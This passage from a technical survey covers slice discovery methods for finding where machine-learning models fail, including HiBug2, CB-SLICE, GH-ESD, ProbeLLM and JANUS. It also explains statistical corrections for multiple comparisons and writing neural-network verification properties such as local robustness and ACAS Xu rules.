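The reports were more useful for explaining a group. The program looked for words that were more common in the reports for a group's errors than in those for correctly classified images of the same class. For support devices, it returned words such as "tube" and "line". For the wrong labels, it returned "portable". Portable machines usually take front views, so a radiologist could have connected the word to front views.

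### HiBug2: generate the attributes first

Groups from an embedding can be hard to interpret. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites automatic descriptions such as "a photo of setup by banana". Its method instead describes the images before grouping them. A language model that can read images proposes the attributes and labels every image, and the method then searches the resulting table for weak slices.

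The language model proposes attributes of the main object, of the background and of the whole image, such as its sharpness. It compares pairs of images and lists how they differ to find attributes that matter for the particular dataset. It also suggests attributes that could make the task difficult, such as an object being partly out of sight. It writes a fixed list of values for each attribute, so that the same condition isn't labelled "dark" in one image and "night-time" in another.

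The search then builds combinations by adding one attribute at a time. Like SliceLine, it skips all narrower versions of a combination that is too small, here one with fewer than ten images, but it doesn't bound the error. It was about 115 times faster than trying every combination of three attributes, and 510 times faster than trying every combination of four.

Chen and colleagues counted a slice as weak if a model's performance on it was at least 0.2 below its performance overall. They found 1,086 weak slices among photos of five kinds of bear for one standard classifier, which confused white teddy bears with polar bears. They found 11,357 for the smallest of four models that locate people's joints. Many of these slices must overlap, and there are too many for any team to read through.

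The small minimum size also means that some slices will fall below the threshold by chance. For a model that is right 78% of the time, this would happen to roughly one ten-image slice in twenty. Chen and colleagues' argument that a few wrong labels hardly change a slice's average holds for a slice of 500 images, but three wrong labels can change the average of a ten-image slice a lot.

The best evidence for HiBug2 comes from repairing models. Adding 500 training images chosen from the bear classifier's worst slices raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random images and 83.2% for images chosen with HiBug, the earlier version. For an object detector, the standard accuracy score rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 for random images. So even if many of the slices are flukes, the worst ones contain enough real failures to be a better source of training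 images than random selection.

### CB-SLICE: concepts the model uses

A description that another model adds afterwards may have little to do with why the tested model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a picture of a skin lesion, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. If the label is wrong, the model either predicted a concept wrongly or combined the concepts badly.

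CB-SLICE uses only the model's mistakes. It sets each concept to "present" and then to "absent", measures how much the predicted label changes, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect. It groups the mistakes by their scores on those concepts, favouring groups whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, it names each group after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

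CB-SLICE can correct a plausible but wrong explanation of a model's mistakes. On the popular Waterbirds dataset, it traced one group of mistakes to the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and the model had wrongly judged some landbirds to be medium-sized. People expect a model to fail on landbirds over water, because most waterbirds in the dataset appear against water and most landbirds against land, but this model classified about 80% of the landbirds over water correctly.

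Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known weak slices. GEORGE, an earlier method from 2020, groups examples within each class by the tested model's own embeddings. The table gives precision at 10 for models that learned the concepts before the labels.

| Dataset | Known weak slices | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
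| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | Certain pairs of handwritten digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

On Waterbirds, 17% of Domino's whole matching group belonged to the known slice, compared with 70% of CB-SLICE's, although the two methods had similar precision at 10. A developer who looked at Domino's ten best examples would have identified the right slice, but most of the group's examples were from outside it.

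However, CB-SLICE had a large advantage because it had labels for the attributes that defined the weak slices. Its concepts included the background for Waterbirds, and hair colour and make-up for CelebA. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a complete and accurate set of concepts. It suits a team willing to build a concept bottleneck model, but Domino or HiBug2 is more practical for a team that already has an ordinary model and unlabelled photographs.

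### GH-ESD: single objects and their surroundings

A street photo may contain twenty objects, and a detector may miss only one of them. Marking the whole photo as a failure doesn't identify the missed object, so GH-ESD, from Zhang and colleagues, examines each object separately.

It starts with hypotheses in ordinary language. A language model suggests some from a description of the task, such as "bicycle at night", and derives others from captions of regions in the images. A second model then looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis fits. The program uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to calculate a score between 0 and 1:

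$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors in a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line rises fast enough. The steepest of many lines can easily be steep by chance, so the researchers also tried a test that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation. This test performed about as well and seems safer.

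For their benchmark, three experienced researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and one model that outlines objects, and defined 21 weak slices for the detectors. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to which slices. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for FACTS, an embedding method that the researchers had adapted to the task. For the five best examples, GH-ESD led by only 0.78 to 0.77 when HiBug2 used the same language model.

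The more useful difference may be that GH-ESD returned only 102 slices, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. A language model acting as judge found that 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched a slice the researchers had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. A sentence can describe a bicycle partly hidden by a person, which is hard to do with separate labels such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden". After GH-ESD found that slice, the researchers gave such images more weight in further training. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle images.

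### Scores that don't agree

Zhang and colleagues made the GH-ESD benchmark easier than real use by replacing every prediction outside the defined slices with the right answer, so all the remaining errors belonged to slices that people had already recognised. A real detector also makes scattered errors that belong to no nameable group, and a program has to find the weak slices among them.

The same method can also get very different scores on the same dataset. Domino's precision at 10 on Waterbirds is 1.00 in the GH-ESD paper and between 0.53 and 0.72 in the CB-SLICE paper. The official validation set removes the link between bird and background, so birds on mismatched backgrounds are common in it. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, where such birds are rare. That probably explains much of the difference, and their validation set is closer to what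 a developer would face.

On NICO++, another image dataset with planted shortcuts, Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27, while GH-ESD scored between 0.64 and 0.69. A perfect score on Waterbirds is therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform on other datasets. A developer choosing between these tools would learn more by planting a few weak slices in their own data and checking which tool finds them.

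### Language models: asking about a few examples

A developer can embed text as easily as images, and can also write new inputs to test a suspicion. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. When asked whether London or Montreal was further north, GPT-5 wrongly chose Montreal, perhaps because it associated cold cities with the north. To test this, they asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, and GPT-5 wrongly answered "south".

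In active slice discovery, a program chooses examples to show a person, who says whether each one belongs to the slice. A simple classifier is trained on the answers, and the program then shows the person the example the classifier is least certain about. This makes good use of the person's time, because labeling another obvious member of the slice would do little to improve the classifier.

The researchers tested this on online comments labeled for toxicity. They used internal numbers from the language model Llama 3.1 8B as embeddings and tried to recover slices that people had already defined. For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 possible labels. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. That classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's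 internal numbers as a longer list with only a few active entries.

Comments about women or Christians were easier to identify than comments that people disagreed with or found sad, probably because the former share distinctive words. The accuracy figures can be misleading for small slices, because always answering "no" also scores well. The method also needs someone to recognise the first few members of a slice, so it is better at finding more members of a suspected slice than at discovering a new one.

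### ProbeLLM: searching for questions that a model gets wrong

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to write new test questions based on existing ones, with web search and code to work out the right answers. It switches between a broad search, which produces questions on topics it hasn't covered, and a local search, which makes small changes to an earlier question.

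The program keeps its questions in a tree, where each new question branches off an older one. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each candidate *v* below a question *u* the score

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

*N* is the number of times the program has extended a branch, and *E* is how many of the resulting questions the tested model got wrong. The fraction is larger for branches with a high failure rate, and the square root is larger for branches that the program has rarely extended. Suppose the program has extended one branch 20 times and found 12 failures, and another 4 times and found 2. With β at 0.5, the scores are about 0.80 and 0.95, so the program extends the second branch next, even though its failure rate is lower.

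Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models, generating 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. Each question cost less than $0.10. These error rates don't estimate how often users will see a failure, because the program searches for questions that the model gets wrong.

Another model describes each mistake, and the program groups the failures by both the question and the mistake. It then compares failures at the edge of each group with similar questions that the tested model got right, to help show where the weakness stops. This gave 10 groups for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4 from the failures on the existing benchmarks alone, and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2. But for the five models with reported figures, between 32% and 51% of the test cases fitted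 no group.

Generated questions can also have wrong reference answers. In a human check, the questions and their reference answers scored 0.936 for correctness. If about 6% of the reference answers are wrong, even a perfect model would appear to fail 6% of the time. GPT-5.2 got an average of 29% wrong in one comparison, so faulty answers could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures. The search may make this worse, because the program treats a faulty question as a success and generates more like it. False alarms make up a larger share of the apparent failures when the tested model is better, so someone should check a few questions from every group by hand.

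### Failure Atlas: when most slices fail

Image generators allow an even larger search. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 758 things with 437 attributes to write prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. It generated 25 images for each prompt it tested and used another model to check whether they matched the prompt. If the generator failed on a simple prompt such as "dog", the program skipped longer ones such as "jumping dog". This assumes that extra detail makes a prompt harder, which is usually but not always true.

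Of the 439,467 combinations the search tried, 247,430 failed, meaning that fewer than 80% of their images were correct. This threshold did not depend on how well the generator did on other combinations. When more than half of the combinations fail, the failing ones are no longer weak slices in the usual sense, and a developer would do better to look for the few attributes that cause most of the failures.

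### ErrorMap: sorting failures by cause

Two wrong answers to the same maths question can have different causes, such as an arithmetic error or misreading the question. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what went wrong in the answer. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. It then merges the labels into categories, batch by batch, and assigns every failure to one of them.

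The researchers applied this to the results of 83 models on 35 datasets, covering areas such as medicine, programming and general reasoning. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 answers in total. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. Logical errors were the most common, followed by answers that left out something the question required. They argue that such omissions have received too little attention. On three benchmarks that people treat as tests of difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning.

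The categories covered 95.2% of the failures. To check the assignments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave another language model each failure with its assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is a lenient test, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. The ranking also depends on which models and datasets were sampled, and models that failed more often have more influence on it.

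ErrorMap can show how two versions of a model differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than Gemini 1.5 Flash on one set of benchmarks, and ErrorMap showed that Pro made far fewer calculation errors and left fewer arguments incomplete. A company that needs calculations might pay for Pro, while one that mainly needs text might not.

But "left out something the question required" describes an answer, and a slice has to describe inputs. The category also contains only failures, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. To turn it into a weak slice, a developer would have to work out which questions lead to omissions, perhaps those with more than five instructions, and then count both the right and wrong answers to those questions.

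## Checking that a weak slice is real

Suppose the lender's model had the same 8% error rate for every kind of applicant. A slice of 30 records would contain 2.4 errors on average, but about 2.9% of such slices would contain 6 or more, an error rate of at least 20%. A search through 1,000 slices of this size would therefore return about 29 that looked weak only by chance. The worst of the 1,000 would probably contain at least 8 errors, an error rate of at least 27%. That is higher than the 24% for self-employed applicants under 25, so a list ranked by error rate could put a chance result above a real problem.

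Testing many slices creates what statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% significance level still gives a false alarm 5% of the time. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 such tests, which produce three false alarms on average. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Slice finding can involve thousands of tests. A slice whose high error rate arose by chance is a false discovery, and a developer who acts on it may pay for new training data that the model doesn't need.

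### Correcting for the number of tests

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the slice were no weaker than the rest. For 6 or more errors in 30 records, it is 0.029. The simplest way to limit false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests (*You've Changed*, 2025). For 1,000 tests, the threshold for each test falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it stays at or below 5% even if the slices overlap.

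The slice of 300 young self-employed applicants passes easily. If their true error rate were 8%, the chance of 72 or more errors would be about 3 in 10¹⁷. That is far below the limit of about 8 in 10¹⁰ that would apply if the lender had tested all 60 million combinations of its ten attributes. But a slice of 30 records would need 11 errors, or 37%, to pass a correction for just 1,000 tests. If its true error rate were 24%, it would have 11 or more errors only about 8% of the time.

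The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates some false discoveries in order to find more of the real weak slices. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported slices that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to groups on which a model does badly. The developer sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most (*k*/*m*) × α, where α is the chosen rate. The procedure reports the slices at ranks 1 to *k*. Here is an invented example with ten slices and a rate of 5%:

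| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | above 0.1 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

The third slice is the last one within its limit, so the developer reports the first three, even though the second exceeds its own limit. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.005 for every slice, and the developer would report only the first. With no correction, the developer would report five.

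Both corrections require the total number of tests in advance, which is a problem if a user keeps asking for more slices. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which treats the significance level as a budget that each test draws on and each discovery adds to. Chung and colleagues use the whole budget on every test because their search starts with the largest slices, where real weaknesses are easiest to detect. However, one early test without a significant result can leave nothing for the slices that follow. In their experiment on census data, alpha-investing identified weak slices slightly more accurately than the other two corrections.

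A correction has to count every slice the program examined. If the lender tests only the 29 slices with 6 or more errors and divides 0.05 by 29, the limit is 0.0017 and a slice with 9 errors passes. A search through 1,000 ordinary slices would produce at least one such slice about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Slice Finder can have the same problem because it tests significance only for slices that have already passed the effect-size threshold.

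### Shuffling errors and holding data back

A permutation test estimates from the lender's own data how large a gap can arise by chance. The lender keeps each applicant's attributes but assigns the 800 errors to random records, which breaks any link between attributes and errors. It then recomputes the gap for every slice, records the largest, and repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the slices overlap in the same way in every shuffle, the test accounts for the overlap and can be less strict than Bonferroni.

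The lender should first divide each gap by the amount it would normally vary. Small slices produce the largest gaps by chance, so comparing raw gaps could hide a slice of 3,000 records whose 11% error rate would almost never occur by chance.

None of this corrects the error rate itself. A slice that came out worst in a search probably did so partly by chance, so its measured error rate is likely to be too high. To correct for this, the lender can split the data before the search, look for weak slices in one part and measure them again in the other. If it re-measured the 29 flukes on 30 new records each, fewer than one on average would again have 6 or more errors. Splitting leaves fewer records for each step. The held-out records also provide an independent check only once, because if the lender changes a slice's definition after seeing their errors, they become part of the search.

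### The JANUS audit of Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combined shuffling with a held-out set in a procedure called JANUS and tried it on the errors of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. On about half of the data, it measures the gap in error rate between examples with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels across the examples. A decoy covers as many examples as the real property but is unrelated to the errors.

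Suppose there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, and that *R* of the properties and *D* of the decoys have a gap of at least τ, in either direction. JANUS estimates the share of false discoveries among the properties as

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,\,R(\tau))}$$

and uses the smallest τ that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, for example, six properties can pass only if no more than 12 decoys do. JANUS then confirms a property if its gap on the held-out data has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

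For the main audit, the researchers wrote 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Half of the questions required one lookup, from project to code. The other half required three, from project to vendor, vendor to subsidiary, and subsidiary to code. The model answered 102 of the 160 correctly. It got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. In one case it returned the vendor's key, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

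JANUS confirmed six properties:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% |
| Three lookups, starting from a staff badge | 72.5% | 24.2% |
| Three lookups, staff badge and similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% |
| Three lookups and similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Three lookups and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% |

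The first five are largely the same weakness. The error rate on three-lookup questions works out to 57.5% when the tables were written as running text and 72.5% when they weren't. The slice combining three lookups with running text looked weak only because JANUS compared it with a group that included all the easy questions. A developer who responded by reformatting the tables would be fixing the wrong thing. Removing one condition at a time from a slice, before acting on it, helps show which conditions matter.

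Repantis and colleagues also used two public benchmarks, on which nobody knows the real patterns. The model missed 66 of 150 questions on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, it missed 59 of the 115 shorter questions they used. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and confirmed none of them. SliceLine found slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2. JANUS's result doesn't prove that those slices were due to chance, because they combined several properties and JANUS tested properties one at a time.

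A separate run on LongBench v2 shows how much a search can exaggerate a gap. The only property that passed the first stage had a gap of 36 points there, but only 5 points on the held-out questions.

To measure false alarms, the researchers shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times for each dataset, so any property confirmed was a false alarm. JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 3.3% of the shuffles for the table questions, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2. With the same held-out check, the rates for Benjamini–Hochberg were 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.4%. In another simulation, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered JANUS's rate on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%. On the real errors, Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit confirmed the same six properties as JANUS in the table questions and none on the benchmarks. Because it found as much with fewer false alarms, Benjamini–Hochberg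 is the better choice for a fixed list of properties.

### When no slice is confirmed

The benchmark results offer little reassurance because JANUS reliably detects only large weaknesses in samples of this size. Repantis and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from a baseline of 40%. When the property added 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of the simulations. The detection rate, or power, reached 80% only when the increase was about 36 or 37 points for samples like the table questions and MuSiQue, and 46 or 47 points for samples like LongBench v2. A model could therefore get 40% of one kind of question wrong and 55% of another, and an audit of this size would almost always miss the difference.

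Larger samples help confirm a weak slice, but not if the true gap is smaller than the test's minimum. JANUS, for example, requires a gap of at least 10 points on the held-out data, so it can't reliably confirm a true gap of 5 points however many questions the developer adds.

The lender has the same problem with moderately weak slices. A slice of 300 applicants with a true error rate of 12%, 1.5 times the average, would remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests only about 7% of the time.

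*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) lists three reasons an audit may find no disparity: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The printed result looks the same in all three cases. In the paper's simulated health data, the size of a gap predicted fairly poorly how often it was statistically significant, and its size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect was a better predictor. Small groups are also common in practice. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares two kinds of clinical model, only 57 of 156 patient groups were large enough for an adequate test.

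"No slice confirmed" is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, so a developer who reports it should also give the smallest gap the search could have detected. A developer can also bound the gap in every group. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) does this by resampling the test data many times with replacement and recomputing every group's gap each time. For each resample, the method records the largest change in any group, after scaling for group size. It then uses those changes to set margins that hold for all the groups at once. A small group gets a wide margin, which shows that the data can't rule out a problem there.

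Cherian and Candès's method can also test whether a gap is large enough to matter. They applied it to false-positive rates in the COMPAS reoffending scores for 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. It flagged groups whose rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of false flags among all flags to 10%.

### A real gap with the wrong description

A significant result shows that a group of examples has a higher error rate, but not that the group's description explains the errors, and developers act on the description. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 11 of the 15 groups that a program discovered among chest X-rays differed significantly in accuracy from the other images. The researchers could only partly explain some of these groups. Two groups had tubes or other support devices in common, but the model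 detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people describe such groups correctly. They ran Domino and another slice discovery program, PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object that an image model sometimes failed to recognise. This gave 40 slices, and they made 20 more groups by picking the model's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, 20 photographs at a time, and wrote down where they thought the model did badly.

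The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of photographs fitting the description, out of 20 |
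|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct descriptions was between Domino and random errors. Both programs did significantly better than random errors on the number of fitting photographs. Domino's slices helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions were still wrong.

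People tend to trust a slice whose members obviously belong together, and many researchers had judged their methods by this coherence. Johnson and colleagues found no link between coherence and correctness. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For example, a program that looks for errors may collect twenty photographs of giraffes behind trees, all of which the model missed, and leave out the hundred that it recognised. The description then fits the whole slice, even though the model has no particular trouble with giraffes behind trees.

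The students also described the same slice differently. The three who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, and all three disagreed for 30%.

The study was small, and its check was approximate. The photographs came from the same test set that the programs had searched, so fewer descriptions might hold up on new photographs. Johnson and colleagues found matching photographs with CLIP, which tends to pick clear views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. They allowed for this by also choosing the comparison photographs with CLIP, and developers who search for examples this way should do the same.

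Domino did worse in a test with new images and no human readers. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) took software-written descriptions of Domino's groups, discarded the nonsensical ones, and gathered 50 new photographs for each of the rest. A strong image classifier failed on 8.6% or 7.3% of these photographs, depending on how the software wrote the descriptions. It failed on 28.5% of new photographs for descriptions that people had refined while watching the model's results. Even for a clear Domino description, of a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, the classifier failed on only 10% of the new photographs. The two studies used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a description needs checking on more than the photographs that prompted it.

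Later research has only partly followed that advice. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues still ranked slices by how consistent their mistakes were and how close together their members were in the embedding space. In their user study for HiBug2, Chen and colleagues asked participants which method they preferred, but didn't test whether the slices led them to correct conclusions. GH-ESD, from Zhang and colleagues, is an improvement because it starts with a written hypothesis and counts the model's successes as well as its failures.

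Yang and colleagues also separate forming a hypothesis from testing it, and SemSlicer's slices include texts that the tested model got right. SemSlicer's labels still need checking. In the one false alarm, a hate-speech classifier was 63.8% accurate on the comments that SemSlicer had labeled as being about gay people, below its average of 69.4%. On the comments that were actually about gay people, it was 70.6% accurate.

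### From a suspicion to a measurement

A search or a discovery program should only propose a slice. The developer then keeps the slice's definition unchanged, gathers fresh examples that fit it and measures the error rate again.

To fix the definition, the lender decides whether "self-employed" includes people with a second job, and on what date an applicant must be under 25. For photographs, someone should be able to tell whether an image belongs in the slice without seeing the model's answer. The developer also decides at this stage what counts as an error and how large a gap would matter. The fresh examples must include everything that fits the definition, whether or not the model gets it right, and the comparison group should come from the same source and period. If the developer re-measures five slices, they correct for five tests rather than the thousands in the original search.

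An approximation from Repantis and colleagues gives the number of records needed. For two groups of equal size, each needs about

$$n = \frac{z^2}{(\delta - c)^2}\,\big[\,p_S(1-p_S) + p_R(1-p_R)\,\big]$$

records, where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub> are the true error rates in the slice and the comparison group, δ is the difference between them, and *c* is the smallest measured gap that the lender will accept. For an 80% chance of success, *z* is 0.84. If the true rates are 24% and 7.5% and the lender requires a gap of 10 points, it needs about 42 fresh records in each group. If the true gap is only 12 points, it needs about 400. With 42 records in each group, a gap of 10 points would still appear by luck about 3% of the time, so a lender that is re-measuring several slices should collect more.

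## Writing a property that a verifier can check

Re-measuring a slice gives the lender a better estimate of its error rate, but no number of fresh records can show that a failure never happens. To show that, the lender needs a property that a verifier can check, consisting of an input region and an output condition. Suppose the lender wants the model to approve everyone who earns at least $60,000, owes at most $5,000 and has never missed a payment. The input region has to limit every attribute the model reads, including those the rule doesn't mention. If the lender forgets to limit age, for example, the verifier may return an applicant aged −3 as a counterexample. The output condition has to define approval exactly, for example as a score of at least 0.5.

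### Turning the property into a search

A verifier looks for an input that breaks the property, so the file it reads describes the failure. The lender would describe an applicant who meets the rule but gets rejected:

$$60{,}000 \le \text{income} \le 500{,}000,\quad 0 \le \text{debt} \le 5{,}000,\quad \text{missed} = 0,\quad 18 \le \text{age} \le 100,\quad \text{score} < 0.5$$

If no such applicant can exist, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers in which every specification likewise defines a counterexample.

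Reversing the last condition can produce a false proof. If the lender wrote "score ≥ 0.5" and the model rejected everyone in the region, the verifier would find no match and report the property as proved. Testing the file on a model that obviously breaks the rule would expose the mistake.

Most verifiers read these conditions in the VNN-LIB format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version that can refer to the same network twice. The lender needs this to compare two applicants who differ only in income.

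### Local robustness

Many of the contest's properties concern local robustness, which means that no small change to one given input alters the decision. For an image *x*⁰ that the model should label *c*, and a largest allowed change ε, the property is

$$f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for all } j \ne c \text{ and all } x \text{ with } |x_i - x^0_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i .$$

Here *f*<sub>c</sub> is the model's score for label *c*, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is one brightness value in the image. A counterexample needs only one other label to score at least as high as *c*, so the file joins the alternatives with "or".

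One benchmark uses colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 brightness values, and lets each value change by at most one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The resulting region around a photograph can contain 3³⁰⁷² different pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits, and they all look the same to a person. But the region leaves out the same photograph made two steps darker or turned by a few degrees.

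A robust answer can still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is locally robust around every image. Proving robustness for a misclassified image would show only that small changes to the image don't change the wrong label. One network in the contest, trained to be provably robust to changes of up to eight steps, classified 57.2% of its test images correctly, and its answer was both correct and proved robust for 35.5% of the images.

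The output condition can be incomplete too. One benchmark for models that find objects in photographs requires that at least one of the boxes the model draws still identifies the original object with enough confidence. A model could satisfy that condition while reporting ten pedestrians who aren't there.

### Monotonicity and if-then ranges

Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, will last. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts only when needed. The networks' input is 400 to 800 sensor values recorded over a series of time steps.

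Collins proposed robustness properties that change 2 to 16 of the values by 5% to 40%. It also proposed monotonicity properties, which shift readings by 5% to 20% from a recorded point and check that the estimate moves in the expected direction. Its if-then properties require the estimated life to be within a certain range when the readings are within certain ranges.

The lender's income rule covers every applicant, but Collins's robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near particular points from the test data, so they give no assurance about a pattern of wear missing from those data. An if-then property can cover a much larger region, but it may allow large errors. For instance, if it permitted estimates from 100 to 300 hours, the network could estimate 290 hours for a bearing with 110 hours left.

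The region of inputs that a property covers can contain inputs that never occur. A box, which limits each value separately, lets a sensor reading jump by 40% and return to normal one time step later, even if the part being monitored wears slowly. A benchmark for networks that help run a power grid uses changes in electricity demand that don't exactly match physical laws. So someone has to decide whether a counterexample could really happen before spending money on fixing it.

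### Rules for particular situations

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that tell an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and reads five numbers about the state of the aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the lowest score wins. A rule for such a system might be that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With *y*₁ as the score for that advice, a counterexample is a state in the region where

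$$y_1 \le y_2,\quad y_1 \le y_3,\quad y_1 \le y_4 \quad\text{and}\quad y_1 \le y_5 .$$

Unlike local robustness, this rule forbids one answer and allows any of the others, so the file joins the conditions with "and". The region can cover a class of encounters, not just the inputs near one recorded example. ACAS Xu has ten standard properties. The contest checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. A proof of one of those six properties doesn't extend to the other 44 networks.

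Such a rule also covers only one piece of advice at one moment. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on how they move and how the pilots respond. To prove anything about the outcome, developers have to add a description of the motion to the problem.

The *cersyve* benchmark does this for nine simpler control tasks. It combines the controller, the equations of motion and a network that marks certain states as safe. The verifier then has to prove, for every state within set bounds, that the marked states respect the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked states. In a similar benchmark for a small drone, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. A proof in that benchmark applies to the approximation, and the real drone may move differently.

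### Changes made by a generator or a moving camera

Limits on individual pixels describe a slanted digit poorly, because slanting moves the ink to different pixels. The developers of the Marabou verifier instead used a generative model, which takes an image and a short list of numbers describing a change and produces the altered image. They connected it to a classifier of handwritten digits and treated the two as one network. The property requires the classifier to stay correct for every list of numbers within a small distance of the one for a typical slant, or "shear".

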